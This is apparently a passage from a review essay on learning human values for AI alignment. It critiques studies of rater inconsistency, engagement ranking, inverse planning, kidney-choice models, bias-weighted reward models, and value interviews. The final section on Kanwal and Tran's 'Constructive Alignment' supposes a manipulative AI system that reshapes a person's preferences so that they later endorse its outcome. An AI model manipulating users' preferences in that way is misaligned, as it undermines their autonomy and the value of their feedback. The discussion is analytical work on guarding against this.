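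Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent scores in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers in their own conversations. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful it would be for an AI to help with various requests. The researchers paired similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on a scale of about 100. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

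Both figures include scores that ought to differ. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 involved the same answer from the chatbot. In PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 pairs of scores were for requests where Ghafouri and colleagues thought one was more harmful than the other. For the requests they considered equivalent, 29% of the pairs of scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30, so the problem is real, but 35.7% is an overestimate.

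The paper also reports that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 19.9%. Part of the gap could arise because the overall rate counts every pair equally, so a few consistent raters with many pairs can lower it, whereas the median counts each rater once. But the median probably comes from a larger set of pairs, used in a robustness check in the appendix. At the same similarity threshold, that set has 43,933 PRISM pairs instead of 683, and 54.9% of them are inconsistent.

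In PRISM, people wrote an opening message and scored each answer from up to four chatbots. If the larger set matches on messages alone, it will contain many pairs of different answers to the same message. Raters are supposed to score those differently, so the 56.4% figure is poor evidence that the typical rater contradicts themselves half the time.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone gave inconsistent scores to an identical answer from the same chatbot. One person said "Hello", got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and scored it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the cases (57%), including this one, as non-attitudes and another 14 (32%) as constructed preferences. In one of those 14, a person gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first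 time and evasive the second. Four more cases looked like carelessness or confusion, and one like a real but unsettled opinion.

These labels depend heavily on the team's judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues called a case a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the scores, and they looked at the type of content to decide. They gave this label to all 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries, seven of the eight factual cases, and none of the other 18. This pattern mostly follows from how they sorted the cases, though they take it as support for their categories. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores.

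Another possible explanation for the "Hello" scores is that the rater compared the greeting with those of other chatbots on the same screen and marked it down when another was friendlier. Because three scores make three pairs, this one greeting could account for three of the 44 cases.

Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and none of those four was a non-attitude. The results are therefore decent evidence that people have no stable view of how good a greeting is, but this matters little for alignment. On contested values, which matter more, the results fit Slovic's idea of constructed preferences better than they fit non-attitudes, though four cases are very few.

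### Whether the inconsistency matters

Random errors in ratings would matter little if they cancelled out. Two of the PluriHarms requests asked, in slightly different words, how to find security flaws in an app. Although 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart, the differences cancelled out, and the average scores were 48 and 49. That didn't happen with two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which averaged 80 and 65. Either the wording biased raters in the same direction, or raters saw a difference in danger that Ghafouri and colleagues didn't.

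Ghafouri and colleagues also report that, in simulated panels of five raters, removing the least consistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. According to the appendix, they dropped the less consistent half, which flipped the verdict for 17 prompts, while keeping only the less consistent half flipped it for 11. It's unclear how these counts produce 18.6%. Part of the effect may come from using fewer raters, since keeping either half flipped some verdicts.

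The measure of consistency is a bigger problem. It compares how much a rater's scores vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random groups of prompts. But requests within a theme aren't equally harmful, so someone who gives a mild privacy request 10 and a severe one 90 looks less consistent than someone who gives both 90. The more consistent raters also gave scores 13 points higher on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as unstable raters being too permissive. It could equally mean that some raters reserve high scores for the worst requests. If so, removing those raters would make the data stricter without making it more accurate.

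A simpler explanation for all these inconsistencies is that raters were inattentive. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the problem persists among raters who pass attention checks, and that it varies with wording and content. They also find that demographic and psychological traits barely predict who is inconsistent. These findings count against the idea that a few careless raters cause all the inconsistency. But attention can lapse on one item and return for the next, and a greeting is where one would expect it to lapse. A random score for "Hello" affects a reward model in much the same way whether the rater was bored or had no preference. The cause still matters for choosing a remedy, because better pay or closer checks might fix boredom but can't create a preference.

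Another reply is that better noise models could handle this. A developer can give each rater and each item its own reliability, so that scores for greetings get almost no weight. This seems right for non-attitudes, and it may also work for some constructed preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that is reasonable to train on. But they object that non-attitudes, constructed preferences and confused ratings need different treatment, and that standard noise models can't handle errors that all go in the same direction.

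The second point is stronger. If one wording makes nearly everyone see more danger, a noise model will treat the shift as a real difference unless the data include the same request in other words. This is the same problem as with Xing's "default". Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of a $5,000 rating task would cost only $250, but this would catch only unstable raters. Detecting the effect of wording also requires rephrased items. The study leaves open whether filtering or reweighting the ratings would produce a better reward model, the result that would matter most to developers.

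### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies have acted on revealed preferences at a much larger scale, by ranking posts by how likely people are to click on, like or share them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether this gives people what they say they want in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). Carroll also co-wrote the 2024 paper criticizing the rational choice model.

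In February 2023, the team collected tweets from the timelines of about 800 Twitter users. Some were the top tweets Twitter's algorithm had picked for each user, and others were the latest tweets from accounts the user followed. For each tweet, the users said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, so engagement carried some information about what they wanted. But they liked the political tweets it picked less than the ones in the chronological feed. Of the political tweets the algorithm picked, 62% expressed anger and 46% attacked the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed.

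Ranking the tweets by what users said they wanted reduced anger and hostility. It could also reinforce echo chambers, because people tended to give better ratings to their own side. What people say they want also has the usual weaknesses of ratings. Some users, for example, may have been embarrassed to admit that they enjoy political fights. But random answers would only have blurred the difference between the two feeds, and for politics the difference reversed. Either the clicks or the answers therefore systematically misrepresent what these users want.

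## Tests of richer models of human choice

A learner can correct a distortion that most people share only if it models the distortion's cause. Resource rationality attributes many such distortions to people's limited time, memory and attention.

### Inferring a goal from a failed plan

Inverse planning infers a person's goal from their actions. In the resource-rational version, the learner assumes that the person plans with a particular limit, such as looking only a few moves ahead or noticing only some of the objects in view. It computes how likely such a planner would be to take the observed actions under each possible goal, then uses Bayes' rule to turn those likelihoods into probabilities for the goals.

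Suppose a driver goes straight over a patch of ice, skids and hits a parked car. The learner considers two goals, getting home and skidding for fun, and starts out 90% confident that the driver wants to get home. If drivers notice everything, someone heading home might cross the ice only 2% of the time, and someone who wants to skid 90% of the time. Seeing the car cross the ice then makes the learner 83% confident that the driver wanted to skid. But if drivers overlook ice half the time, someone heading home will cross it 51% of the time, and the learner ends up 84% confident that the driver was heading home. The crash adds no information about the driver's goal, because the ice is equally slippery for both kinds of driver.

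So a learner can still infer the aim of a failed plan, but only if it has a rough estimate of how often drivers overlook ice, which this one drive doesn't provide. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the learner has to make some assumption of this kind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think resource rationality is a good source of such assumptions because it predicts specific errors that experiments can look for. For example, it explains habits as a way to avoid effortful planning when time is short. They would also give more weight to decisions that people made after longer thought.

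Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, tested the idea on attention. Their simulated drivers plan with a simplified picture of the road. A picture's score rises with how well the resulting plan works on the real road and drops by one point for each object in the picture. A driver overtaking on a highway, for example, should track a car in the passing lane but can ignore one parked at the roadside. Drivers are also biased towards noticing or ignoring certain kinds of objects, as when someone who learned to drive in southern California may tend to ignore ice.

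In the first test, drivers crossed a small grid. They earned 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 10 for hitting a traffic cone and lost 100 for hitting a parked car. Ice made the car slip sideways 40% of the time. The team created 1,000 drivers with random biases about ice, cones and parked cars, and estimated each driver's biases from 125 drives. The estimates were good for ice and cones but worse for parked cars. Hitting a parked car loses so many points that drivers usually keep track of parked cars whatever their bias, so the bias has little effect on what they do.

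Banerjee and colleagues also checked whether standard inverse reinforcement learning could explain a driver who ignores ice by assuming the driver likes ice. They supplied the true rewards for everything else and fitted a bonus for ice, the noise level and the discount rate. The original driver crossed two icy patches about equally often. The best-fitting reward produced an erratic driver who mostly avoided the second patch and sometimes never reached the goal. The team picked this road layout to show that such a failure is possible, so the result doesn't show how common it is.

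The last test used ten real traffic scenes from a dataset released by Waymo, a self-driving car company. Each of 215 simulated drivers noticed only one other vehicle per trip. Three biases influenced which vehicle a driver noticed, and 12 minutes of driving was enough to recover them.

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) did something similar for memory. Its simulated agents had to look at an object in one room and then walk to the matching end of a maze. An agent with perfect memory looked once and went straight there. One with a 70% chance of forgetting the object at each step went back to check, and one with a 100% chance guessed without looking. After 100 steps, the estimated forgetting rate was within 0.01 of the true rate on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

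These results show that the inference can work when the learner has the right model of a person's limits, since the learner used the same model that generated the behaviour. Neither study tested the method on human behaviour, and both gave the learner the goal in advance. In practice, a learner would have to infer goals and limits together. Someone who drives over ice, for example, may like driving on it or may not have noticed it. Banerjee and colleagues leave that problem to later work.

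### The rules behind kidney choices

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, used real choices from Boerstler and colleagues' kidney study. They fitted a separate model to each participant, 15 in one part of the study and 40 in the other. Participants had chosen between two patients described by four or five features, such as how many dependents each patient had and how many years of life they would gain.

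In the first stage, the model applies a separate editing rule to each feature. The rule might ignore the feature, count only whether it passes a threshold, or give each extra unit less weight. One feature can also change the rule for another. In the second stage, the model adds up the edited values to score each patient and predicts the choice from the difference between the two scores, for example with the Bradley-Terry formula.

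This model correctly predicted 90% of the choices held back from the fitting in both parts of the study. Logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results, correctly predicted 90% in one part and 89% in the other. Because participants sometimes changed their answers to the same case, 90% may be close to the highest accuracy possible.

The two-stage model adds a description of the rules people seem to use. One participant cared mostly about dependents and alcohol. A patient's first dependent mattered much more to this person than a second, and years of life gained mattered only if the patient had no dependents. The two-stage model predicted 78% of this person's choices, against 76% for logistic regression, a gap smaller than the variation between test runs.

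Such rules could matter more than one would expect from a difference of two percentage points in accuracy. Logistic regression gives a patient with four dependents four times as much credit as a patient with one, while this participant's rule gives them similar credit. The two models could therefore disagree about patients unlike those in the study. But the study tested the models on the same kinds of patients it used to fit them, so it doesn't show which model would be right about new kinds. The near-tie in accuracy also gives little reason to think that the participant used these rules.

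The best evidence that the method can find real rules comes from five simulated people whose rules Cousins and colleagues wrote. The two-stage model predicted 89% of their choices, compared with 85% for logistic regression, and recovered one simulated person's rule of giving credit only to patients who had waited more than six years.

These results support simple models, since a weighted sum predicts people's choices between options with a few listed features about as well as a model built on the psychology of decision making. The richer model also keeps the utility function. Cousins and colleagues describe their axioms as weaker than the classical ones, but they prove that the first three imply a single score for each patient, with choices depending only on the difference in scores. Their study therefore supports a more flexible utility function. It can't test whether people sometimes have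 no ranking of two patients, because participants had to pick one.

### Giving biased answers less weight

Horter and colleagues also keep the utility function, but they lower β for individual choices that look biased. An AI judge reads the question, the two responses and the person's choice, and estimates how likely it is that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. As that estimate rises past a threshold, β falls from nearly 1 towards 0. In the Linda problem, β is low for a choice that makes the usual mistake but high for one that avoids it, so the method can still learn from sound choices on tricky questions.

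A selective change in β can change which answer the reward model favours, unlike a uniform one. If three people give the biased answer with a β of 0.1 and one gives the sound answer with a β of 0.9, the reward model favours the sound answer. The method still needs someone to give the sound answer, because even a low β moves the reward model slightly towards the biased one.

The main test used about 29,000 questions designed to trigger cognitive biases. Horter and colleagues trained a reward model on simulated preferences, used it to train a language model, and measured how often the language model gave the unbiased answer to 2,900 new questions. Without this training, it did so 42.4% of the time.

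| Biased preferences for each unbiased one | Unbiased answers with β fixed at 1 | Unbiased answers with adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

These improvements are large, but Horter and colleagues simulated the annotators' preferences by marking the biased answer as preferred in a set share of cases, and real mistakes are probably harder to recognise. The method also depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. Compared with a fixed β, the share of unbiased answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four types where its accuracy was below 55%. The method also needs some correct answers to start with, because the team used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find cases where the judge was systematically wrong and reverse its verdicts.

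Horter and colleagues assume that a true preference lies beneath the biased one. This is reasonable for the Linda problem, where probability theory gives the correct answer, but less so when someone forms a preference while answering. There may then be no earlier preference to recover, and the judge's opinion would take its place. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret answers only in situations where psychologists have long found that people choose less rationally. In the lottery experiments, however, people often stood by choices that broke the textbook rules, so a departure from those rules isn't always a mistake.

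### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' own model drops the assumption that a person can rank every pair of options. It has three stages: evaluate, commensurate and decide. Suppose someone with a free Saturday could help a friend move house, visit their grandmother or finish a report for work.

In the first stage, the person judges the options separately by each value, such as helpfulness, family and diligence. In the second stage, they commensurate the values, or put them on a common footing, as far as they can. The report isn't due until Wednesday, so the friend and the grandmother both rank above it. But the person may find no way to rank the friend against the grandmother, and the model leaves that pair unranked. In the last stage, the person chooses to visit their grandmother, perhaps out of habit.

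A standard utility model would treat the visit as evidence that the person preferred seeing their grandmother to helping the friend. In the three-stage model, the visit may show only that it ranked above the report. An AI assistant using this model could ask the person what to do the next time a family visit conflicts with helping a friend, instead of assuming that family comes first.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose this framework without implementing it. They suggest that one way to build it could be multi-objective reinforcement learning, which keeps a separate reward for each value. The system could then put the values in strict order of priority, or maximise some while keeping others within limits. Parts of the framework do exist. The editing rules in the kidney model resemble the framework's first stage, but that model then adds everything up and ranks every pair of patients. Flanigan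 and Si's priority model allows for indecision, but they tested it on simulated people.

Separating the stages also means that a learner must infer more from the same choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions alone may reveal too little about what someone means by helpfulness, and suggest drawing on what language models have learned from text.

### Asking people for their values

Another approach is to ask people directly. For *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) used a chatbot to interview a representative sample of 500 Americans about how an AI should respond to three deliberately divisive requests, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion.

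Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as something a person pays attention to when choosing and cares about for its own sake. Someone picking a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend might check that it is open and intimate enough for a good conversation, but only the intimacy counts as a value. A chatbot asks questions until it can write a card listing what the person pays attention to. Two people who say they value honesty can get different cards, one about matching claims to the evidence and the other about how listeners might misread them.

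Participants then judged which of two cards was wiser for a given request, and the researchers combined these judgements into a network they call a moral graph. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest. The researchers did not train a model on the graph and left that to future work.

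These percentages measure whether people approved of the process. They don't show that the cards predict what someone would want in a new situation, or that a second interview would produce the same card. The graph relies on pairwise comparisons, as RLHF does, though people compare reasons instead of chatbot answers. Comparing reasons is more informative, but the wording could still sway people, and some may have no opinion.

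In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly for what they call thick models of value. The group includes people who worked on the interview study and on the 2024 critique. They argue that preferences mix values with impulses, addictions and social pressure, while written principles are too vague. For example, if a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a chatbot told to be helpful might supply them, refuse, or explain the concepts. A thick model would restrict what can count as a value and record how values are connected, such as that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible. It might exclude acquiring wealth, which is usually a means to something else. Edelman and colleagues compare these restrictions to a grammar, which limits how people can form sentences but not what they can say.

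They report no new experiment and call the approach "still mostly theoretical". Their main worked example is the interview study, which raises a doubt about the comparison with grammar. Some participants wanted the chatbot to tell the girl not to have an abortion because the Bible forbids it. After reflection, they talked about things like opportunities for her to consult trusted mentors. Someone who believes abortion is wrong because God forbids it could object that this leaves out the main point. But Klingefjord and colleagues report that participants overwhelmingly endorsed their cards.

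Values put into words may be constructed too. Participants said they had a clearer idea of what mattered to them after the interview than before it. The interview may have helped them discover values they already held, or it may have helped create those values, since a chatbot chose the questions and wrote the card. Edelman and colleagues, discussing methods that treat values as plain text, warn that after a long conversation with an AI it is hard to tell a user's own preferences from suggestions the user merely accepted. The same problem applies to the interviews. Interviewing the same people again with a different chatbot would show how much the cards depend on the interviewer. If the cards changed, people might still stand by the new ones, but it would be wrong to treat either set as a record of values they had all along.

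### Limiting how AI changes preferences

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that asking people about their preferences helps to form them, and that AI systems will change what people want. They propose rules for that change. An AI system would try to improve a person's well-being within five limits:

- It should not set the person's short-term wants against their long-term values.
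- The person should still endorse the outcome later.
- The person's preferences should not shift too far or too fast because of the system.
- The system should not increase factual errors that affect what the person wants.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

For the third limit, Kanwal and Tran compare the person's expected preferences under the system with what they would have been under some baseline. They cap both the sum of these differences over time and the change at each step. Suppose a video app keeps recommending short, fast clips until a user loses interest in longer films. If the user would have kept watching films without those recommendations, the shift counts toward the total. The limit's effect depends heavily on the choice of baseline. For an AI tutor, Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as the baseline, because education is supposed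 to change people.

Kanwal and Tran have not tested their proposal, which is a mathematical sketch. They leave open how to measure preferences, how strict the limits should be and which baseline to use. The system would have to infer a person's changing preferences from behaviour, feedback and language, so it would still face the problem of telling values from mistakes. A manipulative system could also satisfy the second limit by giving the person the preferences they use to judge the outcome, so the cap on influence would have to prevent this. The proposal also retains a hidden reward function, the person's "true experienced well-being" over time, which the system has to estimate and try to increase.
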